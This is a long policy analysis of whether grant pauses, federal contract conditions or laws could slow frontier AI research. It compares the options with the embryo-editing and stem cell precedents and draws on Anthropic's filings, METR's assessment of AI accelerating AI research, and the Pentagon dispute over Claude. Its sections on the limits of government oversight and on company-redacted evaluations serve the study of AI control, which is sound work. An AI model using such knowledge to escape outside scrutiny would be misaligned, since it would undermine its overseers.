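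A rider lasts only as long as the spending law that contains it. In 2019 Sanford Bishop, who chaired the relevant subcommittee, left this rider out of the following year's draft budget. The full committee restored it after Bishop heard from colleagues and came to see it as a safeguard until other committees wrote permanent rules. No permanent rule has replaced it.

The agriculture budget that funds the FDA for fiscal year 2026 became law on 12 November 2025 as part of *Public Law 119-37* (U.S. Congress, 2025). The House passed its version of the 2027 budget on 4 June 2026, with the rider as section 734. Seed Today's *House approves FY27 agriculture spending bill* says the bill retains the language on heritable editing. The House vote alone does not renew the rider for 2027, because the Senate and the president must also agree to a budget. When the budget is late, Congress usually passes a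 stopgap law that carries the previous year's conditions forward.

### What embryo-editing companies have done

The rider does not stop companies from editing embryos in the laboratory. Jewish World Review cites Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, on the FDA's inability to accept applications, and notes no outright ban on privately funded laboratory work. Several companies entered the field in 2025 despite the rider. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, a biologist who had worked in the field for six years, said in Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) that nobody had previously seemed interested in taking embryo editing to patients.

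Some of these companies failed early. Bootstrap Bio, in California, closed in late 2025, and Manhattan Genomics, in New York, closed in March 2026. A report carried by the Center for Genetics and Society attributes both closures to money problems and internal conflict. Cathy Tie, a co-founder of Manhattan Genomics, then started Origin Genomics. By September 2026, the new company was testing its gene-repair technology on cells in New York, according to *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026).

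The technology investors Sam Altman and Brian Armstrong back another company, Preventive, according to Viterbi Conversations in Ethics' *Build-A-Baby*. The Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive was working towards a gene-edited baby and might conduct experiments in countries where the practice is legal. The company denied this and said it was doing only pre-clinical research, according to NewsNation's *Genetically engineered babies*.

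The lack of American trials is only weak evidence that the rider works, since companies have other reasons to wait. Most of the embryos Egli's team edited were mosaics, meaning that their cells differed genetically. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so it could not be sure the rest of an embryo was sound. The medical market may also be tiny. Undark cites a 2019 estimate, based on 19 single-gene disorders, that fewer than a dozen American births a year involve couples who would pass a disorder to every embryo. Other couples can usually test their embryos and choose a healthy one, although some companies also hope to sell enhancements.

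Private contracts can also restrict privately paid work. The Broad Institute, a research centre, prohibits human germline modification in its written licences for base editing and a newer technique called prime editing. Like a funding condition, this binds only those who accept the terms, but it can bind a company that has never wanted a grant but needs the technology. Non-profit institutions do not need a written licence for internal research.

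Companies have considered ways around the rider, which is the clearest sign that it matters. According to Undark, some may campaign for Congress to drop it, while others may offer their services in countries with looser laws. Before it closed, Bootstrap Bio planned to begin human trials in 2026 or 2027 in Honduras, where it might have avoided American regulation. The FDA's permission is valuable to companies that want to treat Americans in American clinics, but those willing to treat them abroad may not need it.

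## Who pays for frontier AI research, and what a grant pause would stop

American fertility clinics grew even though the federal government refused for decades to fund embryo research, because patients paid them. Frontier AI companies also have paying customers, and far richer investors. Outsiders used to learn about the finances of private AI companies mainly from leaks and press reports. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, gives a much better view.

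### What the companies spend

Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as much as a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports another $9.9 billion for the third quarter, along with $1.7 billion for staff. The computing totals combine developing models with answering customers' requests, so nobody outside the company can say exactly what it spends on research.

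*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic had third-quarter revenue of $16.956 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. Customers' payments therefore covered about 97% of its operating costs. A young cell therapy company, by contrast, may go years without a product to sell.

OpenAI's 2025 accounts became public through a journalist rather than a filing. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives the reported figures as $34 billion in costs and $13.07 billion in revenue, with close to half of the costs going to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest computing supplier.

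Much larger figures for AI funding do not measure research spending. Private investment in American AI companies exceeded $109 billion in 2024, according to *Innovation Lightbulb*, a series from the Washington think tank CSIS, but companies may spend that money on research or sales staff, or hold it for years. The figure is also out of date, since Anthropic alone raised $65 billion in a single round in May 2026. Anthropic's contracts and leases, nearly all for computing, total about $895 billion over roughly two decades. Suppliers own most of the data centres, so Anthropic's own capital spending was only $482 million in the first half of 2026 (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). Adding investment, spending and construction together would count the same dollar two or three times as it passed from an investor to Anthropic and then to the owner of a data centre.

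### What the federal government spends

CSIS puts federal spending on AI research outside defence at roughly $3.3 billion in the 2025 budget year. The newest official figure, from the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), is the $2.8 billion that the administration requested for 2026. The difference does not show that spending fell, because the 2026 figure is a request and includes military agencies.

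Only part of this money goes to anything like frontier research. The agencies reporting AI research include the Departments of Agriculture, Transportation and Veterans Affairs. According to NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, the official count also includes projects whose main subject is not AI. The council describes the government's research as intended to complement industry's investments.

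The totals leave out classified programmes, according to Federal Budget IQ, a budget analysis firm, and this gap is large. They also exclude ordinary purchases, such as the AI contracts that Brookings found at 28 federal agencies in 2026, because an agency that buys a product is a customer, not a research funder.

### Estimating the federal share

The federal share, s, should be a year of federal spending on frontier research divided by a year of spending on it from all sources. Neither figure exists, but the available figures give a range for s. The table starts with the $3.3 billion in federal money and $52.8 billion in company spending, which is Anthropic's computing bill for the first nine months of 2026 plus OpenAI's total costs for 2025. Each row uses a different guess about how much of each sum went to frontier research.

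| Guess | Federal frontier research | Company frontier research | Federal share, s |
|---|---|---|---|
| All federal money, a quarter of company money | $3.3 billion | $13.2 billion | 20% |
| A quarter of federal money, half of company money | $0.8 billion | $26.4 billion | 3% |
| A tenth of federal money, three quarters of company money | $0.3 billion | $39.6 billion | 1% |

The 20% figure is close to an upper limit. It counts every federal AI grant as frontier research, including those for farming, and assumes that the companies spend only a quarter of their money on such research. All three rows also leave out Google, Meta and xAI, so the true share is probably lower than in any of them. A range of 1–3% seems reasonable.

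Classified research could raise the middle estimate to 20%, but only if classified programmes spent about $5.8 billion a year on frontier research. That is more than the spending on all the unclassified AI research in the CSIS figure.

The share is low partly because Congress chose not to spend more. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body, recommended doubling non-defence AI research funding every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. If Congress had done so, and a quarter of the money had gone to frontier work, the middle estimate of s would be about 23%, and agencies would have substantial funding to withhold.

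Measuring research by spending may also understate what universities contribute, because frontier companies spend most of their money on computing, while a mathematician with a good idea costs very little. Counting researchers or published papers would give a much higher federal share. However, a government worried about how fast the most capable models are improving has good reason to count dollars, because companies need enormous amounts of computing to turn an idea into such a model.

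### A warning about AI that speeds up AI research

Suppose officials learn that AI systems are speeding up the research that produces better AI systems. They worry that this process will keep accelerating itself until no one can check that the results are safe, so they stop federal grants for such research.

On 5 November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published the results of eleven weeks of work inside Anthropic. A team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff had interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing and staffing. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised the team, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About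 Twice as Fast* (2026).

The estimate relies mainly on an index that Anthropic uses to combine its models' scores on many tests. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. If so, and if the causes add together, then without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of twice as fast. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing used to train models did not explain the speed-up.

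The size of the effect is uncertain. When METR included other developers' models, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times. Progress on tests with clear answers may not carry over to messier work, and Anthropic's models are already close to the maximum score on some of the tests. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI was contributing, and in informal polls some put the speed-up as high as 12 times, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), although METR gave those answers little weight. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own.

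An official would still have cause for concern. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. Anthropic told investors on 2 November that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. On 10 November, in a further amendment to the filing, it said that it had met that definition, based on what it expected from future models.

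### What the pause would stop

Agencies could stop making new grants for this research within a day, as they did for virus experiments in 2014, and the legal and administrative obstacles would be small. It would be a sharp change in policy, because a White House memo (2025) lists AI first among federal research priorities for the 2027 budget year.

However, the pause would require nothing of Anthropic. In 2014, accidents in the government's own laboratories alarmed officials, and the health department funded most of the risky experiments it then paused. In this case, the warning comes from a private company's research, but officials would be pausing research done by others.

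The formula from the first section, F = s(1 − r) + (1 − s)c, quantifies this. The table shows results for three values of the indirect effect, c, and assumes that nobody replaces any of the lost grants, which makes the pause look as effective as possible.

| Federal share, s | F if c = 0 | F if c = 0.05 | F if c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 6% | 21% |
| 3% | 3% | 8% | 22% |
| 20% | 20% | 24% | 36% |

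With s at 3%, full replacement of the grants would lower F by only three percentage points, while raising c from zero to 0.1 would increase F by almost ten. In the biological cases, replacement had the larger effect. If the government had withheld money for 80% of stem cell research, full replacement would have lowered F by 80 points, and the same rise in c would have increased it by two at most.

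Even these figures are probably too high for the pause in this example, because they include all federal frontier research, while the officials want to stop only research on using AI to improve AI.

### How much the companies still need universities

In cell therapy, c was probably no more than 0.1 in the first years, even though companies licensed university discoveries and hired scientists who had trained on grants. Frontier AI companies have drawn on universities too. The National Science Foundation's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) credits the agency's past grants with "setting the stage for today's AI revolution". The claim has substance, although the agency made it while asking for money. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, owes much to research at the University of Massachusetts in the 1980s, and companies now use it to train models to reason.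 As recently as 2022, Stanford researchers published FlashAttention, a faster way to do one of the main calculations in a language model, and companies soon adopted it.

Other essential ideas did not depend on American grants. The image-recognition system that set off the current boom in 2012 came from the University of Toronto, in Canada. Researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, in 2017. During a pause, companies could still use everything already published. They could lose only discoveries that American universities had yet to make, and only if no company or foreign university made them first.

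Companies also appear to have moved ahead of published research. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the assessment, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could accelerate other AI developers. The removed material included estimates of progress in algorithms, the kind of knowledge that universities might once have supplied. If the explanation is sincere, Anthropic believes it has results that well-funded rivals lack, and university groups presumably lack them too.

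University researchers would struggle to catch up because they can't afford the experiments. The National Science Foundation has requested $655 million for AI in 2027, to cover research, education and equipment across the country. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends that much on computing in about six days. Some of that spending goes to serving customers, but even if only a quarter went to research, the foundation's full-year request would cover less than a month of Anthropic's research computing.

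Frontier companies' dependence on the supply of graduates is more serious. The foundation supports research centres where universities work with companies, and about 30% of the students there take jobs at a member company. Those centres cover many industries besides AI, so the figure is only weak evidence about frontier companies, but these companies do hire people with doctorates.

Suppose new American graduates make up a tenth of a company's researchers each year, and a pause reduces their number by a fifth. If the company could not hire anyone else, it would have 2% fewer researchers than it needed after one year and about 6% fewer after three. The shortage would start later than this, because most students near the end of a doctorate would still finish. The company could also recruit abroad or outbid other employers. Anthropic's spending on staff in the third quarter was more than three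 times what it had been a year earlier.

AI itself may be weakening this dependence. If METR is right that AI accounts for most of the recent acceleration, models now do some of the work that companies once gave to junior researchers. But models cannot yet do the most important work alone, so companies still need experienced people to direct them, and those people began as students. A ten-year pause might therefore hurt companies much more than a two-year one, unless models take over the senior work as well.

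A pause could help the companies in the short run. When Roger Pedersen's prospects of federal funding worsened in 2001, he moved his stem cell laboratory to Britain. An AI researcher who loses a grant can find well-paid work without moving abroad, and some would join the very companies whose progress worried the officials. Then c would be negative, because the pause would increase private research.

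### Investors and voluntary restraint

Companies might also slow down if a refusal to fund research alarmed their investors, who could see it as the first step towards a prohibition. Anthropic still wants outside capital. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a plan to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, to raise between $56 billion and $63 billion before fees. Investors in computing were already nervous that autumn, and shares in three companies that rent out data centres fell by more than 30% in October as investors compared the industry's spending with its revenue.

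But Anthropic could survive a long period without new investors. In October Tully put the company's cash and short-term investments at $122 billion. At the third quarter's rate of spending on computing and staff, that would last more than two years even if every customer left. Spending will rise as new data centres open, but a federal agency's decision to stop making grants is unlikely to drive customers away. Anthropic's contracts also give it a financial reason not to slow down. About 70% of the $630 billion in computing deals that Tully examined are non-cancellable, so the company would have to pay for much of the capacity whether or not it used it.

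Investor caution could matter more for a new company without revenue, or for the banks and suppliers that finance data centres. Probably only a believable threat of prohibition would frighten them, and a grant pause is a weak sign that prohibition is coming. It might even suggest that the government lacked the votes for anything stronger.

Voluntary restraint is harder to rule out, because some company leaders share the officials' worry. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly called for a slowdown in September 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the filing, concludes that Anthropic will not slow down by itself and wants any limits on pace to apply across the industry. He also reads the use of AI to improve AI as the core of its business plan, since Anthropic warns in the filing that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. To join a voluntary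 pause, such a company would have to give up its main strategy while competitors kept theirs, so it would have much more to lose than the virologists who paused in 2012.

For a pause of a year or two, a reasonable guess for c is between slightly below zero and 0.05. With s at 1–3%, F would be at most about 8% and might be zero or negative. If progress fell in proportion to research, an 8% cut would leave Anthropic improving its models about 1.8 times as fast as in the earlier period, instead of twice as fast. METR's margin of error is much wider than that difference, so officials could not tell whether their pause had worked.

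### Who would lose money

A pause would immediately affect researchers who depend on grants, starting with university groups. The harm to those groups would depend on how agencies defined the forbidden research. The National Science Foundation wants to fund AI systems that run experiments on their own in other sciences, as part of an administration programme called the Genesis Mission. A system that plans and carries out chemistry experiments is similar to one that does so for experiments on AI models. A university lawyer reading a vague ban on "AI that accelerates AI research" might be as cautious as some institutions were in 2014, and stop more work than the rules required.

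A grant pause would hurt students even if their own projects continued. The foundation's 2026 budget request lists training the next generation of AI researchers among its aims (National Science Foundation). Surveys taken after the pauses in biological research suggest that some young scientists avoid a field when its funding looks uncertain.

Public computing is the largest item at risk. The 2027 budget proposes $1.2 billion for AI across the Department of Energy, including support for seven AI supercomputers, according to GovExec (2026). Much of this money is for improving energy systems, which nobody in this example wants to stop. But many users share each machine, so an agency would have to either vet each project or stop buying hardware that could be used for the paused research. Boston University and NIH had a similar disagreement over instruments bought with federal grants. Researchers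 without access to public machines would have to rent time from private companies or do without.

Officials should worry most about losing independent safety research. Federal AI research includes work on security and on methods of evaluating models. The pause might cover some of this work, because the obvious way to test whether an AI system can do AI research is to give it a research problem. Officials could exempt such work, as they exempted animal models of SARS and MERS during the 2014 pause.

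The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's testing centre, has a budget of $11 million. Its parent agency, NIST, proposes to raise that to $28 million in 2027, which is about what Anthropic spends on computing in six hours. A pause on grants would not stop work by the centre's own employees, but a broader refusal to pay for their experiments would.

If public safety research stopped and company research continued, the government would know less about the acceleration it was worried about. It would have to rely more on the companies, and on nonprofits like METR that work inside them by invitation.

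### Where the biological cases stop being a guide

Entering frontier AI costs far more than entering either biological field did. The federal government spent $88 million on human embryonic stem cell research in the 2008 budget year, an amount that a few states and wealthy donors could match. No donor could easily replace a frontier company's budget, but none would need to, because no federal grant pays for it. Because of this cost, only a handful of companies can train the most capable models, whereas hundreds of laboratories could work with stem cells. That would make it easier for a government to find and regulate the companies directly, and for the companies to agree among themselves to slow down, but neither advantage makes withholding grants more effective.

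AI companies may also make up for any lost university research faster than the biological evidence suggests. Stem cell researchers needed scarce cells from particular owners, and virologists needed high-containment laboratories and months of animal experiments. AI researchers need chips and electricity, which are also scarce, but they can copy software in seconds and run many experiments at once.

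The pace of research also affects how useful a pause is. The gain-of-function pause lasted three years and two months, and the underlying science moved fairly slowly during that time. At the pace METR estimated, Anthropic would make as much progress on well-specified tasks in the same period as it previously made in more than six years. A doctorate takes around five years, so a pause that worked by reducing the number of trained researchers would have its main effect after the developments it was meant to delay.

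Finally, nobody could evaluate an AI pause the way economists evaluated the stem cell policy. Furman and colleagues could compare American and foreign papers because stem cell scientists published their results. A count of AI papers would mostly cover universities, where the grants were, and could show a large fall in research while the companies' unpublished work continued. METR came closer to measuring that work, but only because Anthropic gave it access. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and making models more capable midway through the assessment. To find out whether their pause had slowed frontier research, officials would need information that companies have no duty to give to a funder whose money they do not take.

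## Federal contracts as a lever on AI companies

Frontier AI companies take few research grants, but they sell to the federal government. They may also come to want public land for data centres, faster power permits or government-backed loans. Officials could offer contracts or any of these other benefits only to companies that agree to pause certain research. This is the best reply to the argument that a funding pause cannot reach private laboratories. It is compatible with the premise that a condition binds only those who take the money, because AI companies take some.

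### How a purchase differs from a grant

Because a grant pays for the recipient's research, the funder naturally sets rules about that research. A purchase contract instead pays for something the government wants to use, so its terms mostly concern what the product must do, how secure it must be and what the buyer may do with it. The seller can refuse the terms or charge more to cover the cost of meeting them.

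The government has broad freedom to choose its suppliers, and it can debar a company, excluding it from federal contracts altogether. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) cites a rule that also bars federal contractors from giving a debarred company a subcontract worth more than $45,000, unless it is for a commercial off-the-shelf product. Much commercial AI would probably qualify for that exception.

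The federal government sets conditions on the AI it buys. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without permission. An executive order that July required agencies to buy only language models that met its standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. The Defense Department tests each new Anthropic model before approving it for use. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

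None of these rules requires a supplier to stop research. Presidents have sometimes used contracts for wider aims, as when Barack Obama set a minimum wage for contractors' workers in 2014. A pause condition is therefore conceivable, but it would be a new kind of contract term for AI.

### What the companies could lose

In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, or $100 million a year. According to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, Anthropic's annualised revenue was $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $47 billion by late May 2026. The agreement's yearly value was therefore at most 1.1% of the first figure and 0.2% of the second. Futurum Group warns that Anthropic's accounting makes its revenue look larger than that of some rivals, but halving the May figure would raise the share only to 0.4%.

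OpenAI, Google and xAI received agreements with the same $200 million ceiling that summer. If OpenAI had earned the full amount in 2025, it would have made up 1.5% of the company's revenue. For Google, whose parent company takes in hundreds of billions of dollars a year, the share would be below 0.1%.

These figures understate total exposure because they leave out other agencies and the contractors that build AI models into what they sell to the government. Anthropic told the California court that losing all business with federal agencies and defence contractors would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If that meant $5 billion, the loss would be about 7% of annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic had an interest in making the harm look large, but the government did not rebut the company's estimate.

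### How large a contract would have to be

In the leverage test, a company that loses a sale loses only the profit on it, because it also saves the cost of supplying the product.

The value of frontier research to a company is hard to measure, but the company's valuation is a starting point. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, largely because they expected it to keep improving its models. The table shows how large federal sales would have to be for such a company to halt a line of research, depending on how much of its value it would lose by halting. It assumes a 30% profit margin, a five-year contract and no chance of evading enforcement.

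| Value lost by halting the research | Loss in dollars | Federal sales needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $9.7 billion | $6.4 billion |
| 5% | $48 billion | $32 billion |
| 10% | $97 billion | $64 billion |

Even the smallest of these contracts is 64 times the annual value of Anthropic's defence agreement. The federal government spends more than $100 billion a year on information technology, so it could conceivably award a $6.4 billion contract, but not a $64 billion one. If the company thought it had an even chance of hiding the research, every figure in the last column would double.

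For research that a company considers vital, as Anthropic considers using AI to improve AI, the loss would probably be closer to 10% than 1%. It would be smaller if the government imposed the same condition on every supplier, because a company that paused would then fall less far behind its competitors.

### The dispute over Claude

In early 2026 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, used its contracts to put heavy pressure on Anthropic. It wanted fewer limits on its use of AI, not less research, but the dispute is still the best available test of what contract pressure can do.

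American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's main model, since 2024. In autumn 2025 the defence department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. By January 2026 its terms for defence users permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

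On 24 February Hegseth gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would declare it a *supply chain risk*, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. Alternatively, he threatened to use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law that lets the government compel companies to comply.

Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth went further and announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. He formally designated the company a supply chain risk on 3 March, under two separate laws. A day later Emil Michael, the official who had written the department's risk assessment, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close"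 to a deal.

Within days, the Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies moved to stop using Claude. Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, reports that the Defense Department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, but government lawyers later argued in California that the government had not yet terminated Anthropic's federal contracts.

### Two courts, two answers

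Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because Congress had assigned challenges under one of the laws to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no fair chance to respond. She also found that the law used in that designation covers covert sabotage by an adversary, not a supplier that openly insists on its terms.

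Lin left the department free to stop buying from Anthropic. She distinguished the government's power as a customer to end or refuse a contract from its power as a sovereign to regulate what private companies do. Hegseth's order to military contractors was regulation, and the government conceded that no statute authorised it.

The appeals court was more favourable to the government. On 8 April it refused to suspend the other designation (order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026), and on 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defence work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

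The 2018 law in that case is broader. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority read it to cover any person who might manipulate a product so that it stopped working for the government, whatever the motive. The majority also found that the department acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the department's demands or risk the same label.

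Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it. The full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

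Some critics think Lin gave the government too little discretion. Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, an America First Policy Institute statement, that a military customer faces uncertainty when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product. That is a fair reason to buy from someone else, but it hardly justifies barring the supplier from unrelated business with defence contractors.

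### Whether the pressure worked

Anthropic said at the outset that no "intimidation or punishment" would change its position on the two restrictions, and it was still fighting the designation in court nearly nine months later. The lost agreement was too small to matter much to a company of its size, but Anthropic also held out against measures that it expected to cost billions.

The two restrictions earned Anthropic little or nothing directly, so a company that cared only about profit would probably have dropped them. Anthropic told the court that dropping them would contradict its "deeply held values". Other companies may be easier to pressure, or may not have objected at all. Hegseth told Amodei that many other vendors had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of the break.

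A research pause would be harder to obtain than an "any lawful use" clause, because a pause would threaten every company's future income and not just its principles. A company whose leaders already want the industry to slow down, as Amodei does, might be an exception, because a condition on all federal suppliers would hold back some of its competitors.

The greatest danger to Anthropic came from its other customers. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with fears about being associated with it, and investors raised similar concerns. One partner switched to a competing model for its work on a Food and Drug Administration contract. Anthropic tried to reassure customers that the designation covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of defence contracts.

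Hegseth's order to contractors would have been far more damaging if it had survived. Amazon and Google are military contractors that supply Anthropic with computing power, so the order, read literally, would have cut Anthropic off from much of the computing it needs to train models and serve customers. Under the leverage test, a threat of that size could outweigh the value of almost any research. But it was also the measure without a legal basis. If Congress supplied one, the government would be barring private companies from doing business with each other, which is closer to a prohibition than to a purchasing condition.

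The amount of business Anthropic lost is hard to estimate. Claude topped Apple's list of free American apps the day after the break, according to LightSource, and revenue grew rapidly through the spring. Lin gave the revenue figures little weight because she had blocked most of the measures by then. But the designation under the 2018 law stayed in force throughout, so the growth suggests that exclusion from defence work alone did limited harm.

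Anthropic still warns investors in its prospectus that government actions could cause lost revenue, disruption and damage to its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that the company also warned of "disproportionate regulatory action" over its stance on safety. Trade associations told the California court that their members, who also sell to the government, feared similar treatment. Punishing one company may therefore make others more compliant, even if that company resists.

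The appeals court's ruling would probably not help a government that wanted a research pause. The 2018 law concerns risks to the products that agencies use. A company that keeps experimenting with future models does not obviously make its current ones less reliable, so officials would need a different legal argument.

### The government needs the companies too

A customer that relies on a product loses something when it stops buying. Fortune (2026) reported that the Defense Department gave itself about six months to remove Claude and had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other models by mid-June. Meanwhile, other officials were discussing how to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity skills. The California court cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying Mythos in April, less than two months after Trump told every agency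 to stop using Anthropic's technology.

The department could replace Anthropic because rivals offered similar models on terms it liked. A pause condition would leave it with fewer alternatives. If every frontier company refused to stop its research, the government would have to give up the best models or drop the condition. Companies would know this, so they would be less likely to believe a threat to end their contracts.

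### Land, power and credit

Some AI companies might come to depend on the government if it became the largest customer for AI in defence, health care and tax collection. So far, private demand has grown much faster than government demand. Anthropic's defence agreement, worth $100 million a year, equalled 1.1% of its revenue at the end of 2025. To equal the same share in May 2026, the agreement would have had to grow to about $520 million a year.

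The government may gain more leverage as a landlord. In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, for private AI data centres. A company that has not yet built can go elsewhere, so it would accept a research condition only if federal land were much better than the alternatives. Once it has built a $10 billion data centre, losing the lease could cost it most of that sum, about as much as the smallest loss in the table. Companies can foresee this, so they would presumably insist on long leases that rule out new conditions, or build on private land.

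A federal lease might not bind the AI company. Where a supplier owns the data centre, as with most of those Anthropic uses, a condition in the lease would bind the supplier. It would apply to Anthropic only if the supplier included it in its contract with Anthropic, much as DNA screening rules reach private laboratories through the firms that sell to them.

Federal credit gives the government less leverage. Suppose a federal guarantee lowered the interest rate on $20 billion of borrowing by one percentage point. The company would save $200 million a year, or $1 billion over five years, about a tenth of the smallest loss in the table. If the conditions became too burdensome, it could refinance with private lenders. The guarantee would be worth much more to a smaller company that could not borrow without it.

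If a company legally needs a permit to build or connect a power plant, withholding the permit works like the rider on embryo editing, and private money cannot substitute for one.

### Companies that sell nothing to the government

A purchasing condition does not bind a company with no federal customers, and a strict one would encourage other companies to give up theirs. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Defense Department move to another supplier if it was unhappy with Anthropic's terms. If federal contracts required a pause, the companies that valued their research most would be the first to leave the federal market. The government would then buy from those with the least to give up, while the research it was worried about continued elsewhere.

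Officials could stop a company from moving its research to a sister firm, since Hegseth's designation already covered Anthropic's subsidiaries and affiliates. But they could not use contracts to restrain an independent laboratory with private investors and customers. Such a laboratory could also recruit researchers from the companies that had agreed to pause.

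## Rules that bind whoever pays

A laboratory that takes no federal grants and sells nothing to the government has no federal money to lose, so the government needs a law to stop its work. Biologists have worked under such laws for decades. Some ban a kind of research outright, while others license it and allow most of it. AI developers face fewer such laws, and those already enacted mostly concern disclosure. In late 2026, members of Congress proposed several that would go further.

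### Laws on embryo research

Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 makes it a crime to create, keep or use a human embryo outside the body without a licence from a public regulator. The Act applies whether a research council, a charity or a company is paying. Working without a licence carries a sentence of up to two years in prison. Keeping an embryo for more than 14 days, which no licence can allow, carries up to ten.

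The Act still allows a great deal of research. In early 2001 Parliament added the study of serious disease to the permitted purposes, which allowed work on embryonic stem cells. In 2016 the regulator licensed Kathy Niakan, a biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, to edit the genes of embryos. Dieter Egli's team at Columbia needed no such licence for its editing experiments. Roger Pedersen left California in 2001 for Britain, where the law controlled embryo research more tightly but the government was willing to fund it.

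Germany's Embryo Protection Act of 1990 made it a crime to use an embryo for any purpose other than its own preservation, so nobody there could lawfully make an embryonic stem cell line. Scientists could still import lines from abroad until the Stem Cell Act of 2002 forbade that too, unless a federal agency approved the project and the line had existed before 1 January 2002. Parliament later moved the cutoff date to 1 May 2007.

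Like Bush's policy, this one accepted old stem cell lines and refused new ones. But an American scientist who wanted to study a newer line could seek private funding, while a German scientist who studied one risked up to three years in prison, even if a private company paid for everything.

Some American states also passed prohibitions that covered private laboratories. A South Dakota law of 2000 made it a crime to destroy embryos for research or to use cells that others had obtained that way. Michigan banned research that destroyed embryos until voters changed the state constitution in November 2008, but scientists there could still study cell lines made elsewhere. Scientists could also avoid these state laws by working in another state.

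### What happened to research under prohibitions

Vakili and colleagues sorted countries by their stem cell policies from the early 1990s to the late 2000s. They classed ten as constrained, including France, Germany, Italy and Japan, and 34 as flexible, including Britain. They treated the United States separately. The table gives each group's share of papers on human embryonic stem cells and in two comparison fields.

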